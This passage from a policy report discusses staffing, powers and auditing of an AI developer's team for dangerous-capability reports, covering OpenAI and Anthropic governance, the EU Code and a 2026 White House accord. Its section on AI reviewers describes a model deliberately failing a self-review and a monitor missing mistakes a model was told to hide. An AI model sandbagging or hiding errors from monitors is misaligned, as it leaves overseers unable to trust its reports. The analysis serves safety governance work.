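| Chemistry, nuclear and loss-of-control specialists | 0 | Two named people for each subject |
| Lawyer and government liaison | 0 | One of each, with a deputy |

The team would have 11 full-time staff and cost $4.4 million a year at $400,000 each. A company with fewer reports could combine some roles, for example by having the threat modeller also act as incident lead. The data scientist shouldn't also sort the reports, because people often miss their own mistakes.

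Borrowed experts have other jobs, so they may not be free when the reports team needs them. A chemist on the safeguards team may have a deadline in the same week as a release, and the chemist's manager has no reason to give up the time. The agreement therefore has to specify how many hours the reports team can claim and how quickly. In the example, 180 hours a year averages three and a half hours a week, but a single urgent report might need all 60 of its hours in one week.

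There is also a good argument for leaving specialists where they are. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who sit with the engineers know the models better and can get a safeguard changed by talking to the next desk. The cost, according to TNW, is that no single team sees the whole picture. (OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.)

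A virus expert's knowledge is just as useful to the team when the expert works in another department, so the company can borrow that person. But only someone who reads both cyber and biology reports can notice that one of each describes the same new skill. The coordinator, the threat modeller and the data scientist should therefore probably be full-time members of one team, even if everyone else is borrowed.

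Contractors are useful for rare subjects and busy periods, and they may be more willing than employees to give bad news, though they also want to be hired again. Each new firm adds people who could leak the finding, and a contract, a background check and a computer account can take weeks to arrange. A company that may need an outside virologist should sign the contract and test the virologist's access before a report arrives, so that validation isn't delayed.

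### Burnout and turnover

Some of this work is unpleasant. Anthropic tells applicants for the cyber post that they may see violent or psychologically disturbing material. The work can also be discouraging, because most of the reports that reach experts are false. A biologist who spends a year disproving claims may reasonably decide to go back to research. Keeping biologists therefore requires giving them time for their own projects, which is one reason not to plan on each of them handling reports for 40 hours a week.

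OpenAI's safety staff have changed often. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half the staff who once worked on artificial general intelligence safety had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* names several more departures in 2026, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of the company's safety teams.

OpenAI's head of preparedness role has changed hands repeatedly, even after the company offered high pay. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), OpenAI reassigned the first head in mid-2024 and gave the work to two executives, one of whom left and the other moved to recruiting. OpenAI then advertised the job at $550,000 plus shares. TNW reports that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran the team for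 about five months before moving to other safety work in the company.

Each departure affects a small team more than a large one. Suppose one person in five leaves each year, and the company takes six months to find and train a replacement. A team of 11 would be short of about one person on average, which it can plan for by hiring a twelfth. Roles that only one person can do are a harder problem. If there are eight such roles, the chance that at least one of those eight people leaves during the year is 83%. The company can cover these roles more cheaply with written procedures and deputies than by hiring a second person for each, provided the deputies sometimes do the job.

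### Replacing reviewers with AI

AI already does most of this kind of work when the volume is high. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, far more than its staff could have examined by hand. Anthropic also says that its systems for detecting misuse in real time are versions of Claude.

If an AI system did all the sorting in the example and half of the checking and validation, the work left for people would fall from 6,300 hours to 2,850. With staff busy 70% of the time, the company would need about four people instead of nine. But four people can't cover every subject and answer the phone every night. As AI takes over more of the work, the number of staff will depend less on the workload and more on how many kinds of knowledge the company needs at short notice.

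A harder problem is that the reviewer may be the model under review, or a closely related one. This problem doesn't arise when a company asks Claude whether a user is breaking the rules. But if the company asks Claude whether Claude's own advice on viruses is dangerously good, any gap in Claude's knowledge of virology could affect both the advice and the review.

How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answer. If an AI reviewer reports that the model broke into a test network, a computer can confirm it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what the model can do, and the reviewer might have failed on purpose. That possibility is hard to dismiss because, in OpenAI's experiment with Astra, a monitor missed most of the deliberate mistakes that the model was told to hide.

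A company can let AI do most of the searching for dangerous capabilities because it can check what the AI finds. When the AI finds nothing, the company could try another developer's model, which would miss different things, but that means sending the report to a competitor's computers. A model with public weights avoids this, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the attack on its systems, but such a model may be too weak to understand what a newer one has done. A human specialist still has to read the transcripts for the few reports where the AI finds nothing and the harm would be catastrophic. In the example, there might be five of these a year, and at 60 hours each they would take less than a third of one person's time.

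## What authority the team needs

Without enough authority, a reports team can confirm that a model is dangerous and still change nothing. In the virologist's hypothetical case, the engineer might wait a week for permission to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The biologist's manager might not release them from other work, and the executive in charge of the next launch might not hear the result until the day after the launch.

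### Five powers

A company can prevent this by authorizing the team in advance to access models and records, call on any expert, briefly pause a model's release or use, go directly to the board, and report outside the company.

The team has to be able to run a model to check a claim about it, so it needs access to unreleased models, logs and computing power. It shouldn't have to request these from the people whose work it is checking, because a manager who gets a request for logs has time to prepare an explanation before anyone has read them. Computing power is likely to be scarce around a launch, when reports also peak, so a standing allowance works better than a request each time. The allowance doesn't need to be large, since the 149 attempts in the earlier cyber example would cost about $25,000.

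The team needs the right to call on any expert, to settle arguments over specialists' time. A workable rule is that a specialist, such as a chemist, starts the same day the team asks, and the specialist's manager can appeal afterwards.

The authority to impose a short hold lets the team delay a launch or restrict a model while more senior people decide what to do. Without it, the team has to persuade an executive first. That executive may be unreachable, for example on a flight, and the model stays in use in the meantime.

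The direct line to the board matters because directors get most of their information from executives. Even an honest executive who wants to launch may shorten three pages of doubts to one sentence. With a direct line, the head of the team can send the board a finding unedited and discuss it without the chief executive in the room.

Finally, the team may learn something that a government agency needs to know but the company's leaders would rather keep quiet. The company can let the head of the team call one or two named agencies about a confirmed catastrophic capability, telling the leaders at the same time instead of asking them first. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who manage catastrophic risks if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from such a risk.

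People argue most about the hold, because it costs the company money whenever the team is wrong.

### Advice or a veto

A chief executive can see harms from delaying a launch that a reports team can't. For instance, if a model that finds software flaws is delayed, hospitals that would have used it must wait longer to fix their own systems. If the chief executive makes the decision, one person answers for all of its consequences. An advisory team can also be more candid. It can simply report a 10% suspicion, whereas a team with a veto has to turn that suspicion into a yes or no while colleagues lobby it. People who want launches to go ahead will also try to influence who holds the veto, so the job may go to someone unlikely to use it.

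The main argument for a veto is that most of the damage from a dangerous capability would fall on people outside the company. In the earlier example, a month's restriction cost $20 million and a real capability carried $500 million of expected damage, so the restriction was worthwhile if the report had more than a 4% chance of being true. Suppose the company expects to bear 10% of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. The restriction then saves the company money only if the report has more than a 40% chance of being true. If the company expects to bear less than 4% of the damage, the restriction costs it more than it saves even when the report is certainly true.

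Many executives care about more than the company's costs, but the cost of a delay is immediate and fairly easy to estimate, while the danger is uncertain and may never materialise. A launch can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to give the team a permanent veto. People judged only on preventing harm bear none of the $20 million cost, so they have an incentive to restrict a model on any suspicion.

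A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise. It might work like this:

- The head of the reports team, or the incident lead on duty, can delay a launch or restrict a model for 72 hours without permission.
- A named executive can end the hold early, but only in writing, with the evidence they read and their reasons for disagreeing.
- The board gets the executive's decision and the team's reply within a day.
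- If nobody has decided after 72 hours, the hold continues.

At $20 million a month, a three-day hold costs about $2 million, so twelve a year would cost $24 million. If one of the twelve concerned a real capability and the restrictions worked, that hold would prevent about $50 million of expected damage in its three days. The team could be wrong about the other eleven and still save the public more than the holds cost the company.

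The compromise has weaknesses. An executive could overturn every hold with a two-line explanation. The board can deal with this by counting how often executives overturn holds and reading their reasons. Lawyers worried about lawsuits may discourage frank explanations. Seventy-two hours is far too short to confirm most biological findings, so the executive will usually have to decide on those without proof.

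OpenAI already has a similar rule for its own AI agents, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule doesn't cover launches.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

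That rule weakens the group when leadership wants to launch, but it also prevents a slow committee from delaying an urgent restriction. For a danger that develops quickly, the framework has a fast track in which the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI acted quickly on Astra in August, but TNW notes that the company hasn't said who made the decision.

A committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process. The committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework describes no way for the advisory group to report directly to the committee, so the directors may depend on the executives they oversee for information. When the board formed the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024), so he would help oversee his own decisions. The committee then spent 90 days reviewing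 the company's safety processes. OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations, the first of which was independent governance.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to continue developing or releasing models. GovAI notes that the officer's post dates from the original policy. The officer also reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources and receives reports of possible breaches.

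This is closer to a veto, because the officer has to approve relevant decisions about models. But the policy's governance section has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and the officer, as an employee, may find it hard to keep refusing.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the directors and is meant to be independent of shareholders. Both must approve a risk report in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous and this one adds little risk. Anthropic is right to be suspicious of that argument, since every developer could make it about every other. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the choice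 of reviewers, according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026).

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The advisory group receives test results and can request deeper tests. Employees can request a summary | At least 200 employees receive the full risk report |
| Experts | The group may seek independent opinions | In-house experts draft the report, and trusted outsiders usually comment |
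| Hold | The group can only recommend one | The officer and the chief executive decide together |
| Line to the board | Mainly through leadership | The board receives risk reports, staff comments on them and quarterly updates on suspected breaches |
| Raising concerns | Staff can report suspected breaches under a separate policy | Staff can report breaches anonymously, and their contracts can't stop them from raising safety concerns publicly |

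Both companies wrote these rules mainly for planned decisions about models. Neither policy describes a temporary hold that the people checking an unexpected report could impose themselves.

### Reporting a breach without retaliation

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches, and it published the policy in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. Anthropic promises to protect whoever made the report and to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

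The policy has a narrow scope. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, examined what was apparently the previous version and noted that it covered only breaches of the scaling policy, not every violation of the law or other misconduct. It seemed to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees.

Suppose an employee sees a worrying virology report sit untouched for a month. The employee may be right that the delay is dangerous but unable to name a rule that anyone has broken. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy made this more likely, because much of the policy now consists of public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". The informal route helps a little, since the employee can at least ask.

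### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm have published less about who makes these decisions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the company's most comprehensive approach yet to severe risks, and the company updated it in April 2026. The company's advertisement for a risk modelling lead says that this person represents the risk assessment programme in launch decisions, which does not necessarily mean that the programme has a vote.

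Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only its safety and security chapter. Both companies' leaders later signed the White House accord described below, which commits the companies to oversight by a board committee.

### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

The history of OpenAI's Preparedness team bears on whether to keep these powers in one team or spread them among several. OpenAI was already developing its approach to catastrophic risks in October 2023, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The framework that followed in December set up a dedicated Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The team tested models and reported to the group.

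Its leadership changed repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 before Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026. In July, OpenAI folded its safety work back into its research organisation, and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cyber. OpenAI reportedly called this streamlining. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that each subject now has its own leader, so the disagreement is largely about whether these leaders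 still make up a team.

These events don't clearly favour either design. OpenAI had a central team in May and June, when staff noticed early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in but let the tests continue. The split came before August, when OpenAI decided it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and paused some training, so the new arrangement didn't prevent the company from acting.

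Both facts are weak evidence. The Preparedness team may never have heard about the early warnings, and it may have run the tests that caused alarm about Astra. The team also changed leaders so often that OpenAI never really tried a stable central design.

The clearest advantage of a central team is that everyone knows who is responsible. TNW points out that regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can hold a named team to account for a missed warning. The team's members also don't depend for promotion on managers who need to ship a product. But the team is distant from the engineers, and the company can abolish it in a single decision. TNW counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, though OpenAI disputes this.

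Specialists spread across several teams are harder to cut all at once, and they work close to the people who can fix a problem. But their influence can fade without anyone announcing a change. For example, product work may gradually take up a biologist's time until little is left for reports. If the cyber and biology leads are each slightly worried about the same model, there may also be nobody responsible for deciding whether their combined concerns should stop a launch.

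A company can combine the designs by keeping specialists with the engineers and giving a small central team the list of cases, the power to impose a hold and direct access to the board. The head of that team should also have a say in the specialists' performance reviews. Otherwise, a specialist who spends a month on an urgent report may look unproductive to a product manager.

A company that reorganises should reassign each power to a named person. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the framework. If nobody now holds that post, someone else needs to take over its duties.

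### What the EU asks for

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to assign four kinds of responsibility. A board-level body, such as a committee, oversees how the company manages severe risks. Senior executives own the risks and respond to serious incidents. At least one executive supports and monitors that work, and can't also run the research or product development that creates the risks. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the system works.

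The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which covers most of the access a reports team needs. The Code is vaguer about authority. It separates the person who monitors a risk from the people who create it, but doesn't require the company to let that person stop a launch.

OpenAI has assigned oversight under the Code to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Those directors can oversee a model built in California only if someone sends them the evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the advisory system in the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases.

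### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
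- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of the above

The last layer could improve on OpenAI's current framework because the committee would hear directly from the auditors and the people who run the controls.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

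| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| If possible, a meeting of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

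The pledge requires companies to monitor certain "key areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also give the internal team no power to delay a launch and set no minimum size for it, so a company could meet the first deadline by giving two existing employees a new title.

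*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies may still take it seriously because the government abruptly restricted Anthropic's models in June. But they could try to keep the administration happy without giving a reports team real authority.

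The accord's internal team also has a different job from a reports team. It checks whether the company's controls work, and those checks should cover how the company handles reports. If the same people do both jobs, they will be auditing their own work.

### Checking that nobody buried a report

Staff can bury a report without deleting it. They can leave it out of the log, lower its severity, close it after a cursory check, or keep it open until after the launch. Most of these actions also have innocent explanations, so an auditor has to look at individual cases.

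An auditor who reads only the reports team's own log will miss any report that nobody logged. The audit should therefore start with other records, such as inboxes, bounty programmes and automated monitoring alerts, and check whether each report in them has an entry in the log. Rich Barton-Cooper's email to xAI, which received only an automated reply, should be in an inbox even if nobody opened a case. The auditor can also ask finders what they sent and what they heard back.

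An auditor can also work backwards from something that went wrong. An auditor studying the Hugging Face break-in would look for every earlier sign that agents had reached the internet, then find out who saw each one and how they responded. That should lead to the team that noticed the problem in late May and to the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a few buried reports. If staff have buried 10 of 1,000 reports, an auditor who reads 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of finding at least one. But if 8 of the 10 are among the 100 reports that someone closed or downgraded in the month before a launch, an auditor who reads 50 of those 100 has over a 99% chance.

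This works only if the log keeps its history, so staff should be able to add to an entry but not rewrite it. If someone changes a report from "catastrophic" to "serious" two days before a release, the auditor can then see who did it and why. OpenAI's framework calls for a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. An auditor could compare that record with what leadership then did, and check whether the board knew about any differences.

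Auditors can also send invented reports through the public channels and check whether they reach an expert. If 20 out of 20 do, the company is probably losing fewer than 14% of such reports. The loss rate could still be fairly high, and staff may spot the fakes, so auditors shouldn't rely on this test alone.

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its scaling policy about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. Reviewers could confirm that a biologist looked at a report before someone closed it, but not that the biologist had enough time.

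When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The missing techniques matter much more to a reports team than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

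Internal auditors know where the records are and can look at any time, but they work for the company, so they should report to the board committee, not to the executive who runs the reports team or the one in charge of launches.

Outside reviewers are more independent only if they can afford to lose the client. For its risk reports, Anthropic wants reviewers who know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead and whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI companies. Neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. These are good criteria for an auditor too, but Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Six companies looking for auditors by 31 December may therefore have few good candidates.

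The auditor's contract should guarantee access to the original logs, private interviews with staff and a meeting with the board committee without executives present. It should also require the auditor to tell the reports team and the committee the same day if the auditor finds a buried report about a danger that still exists.
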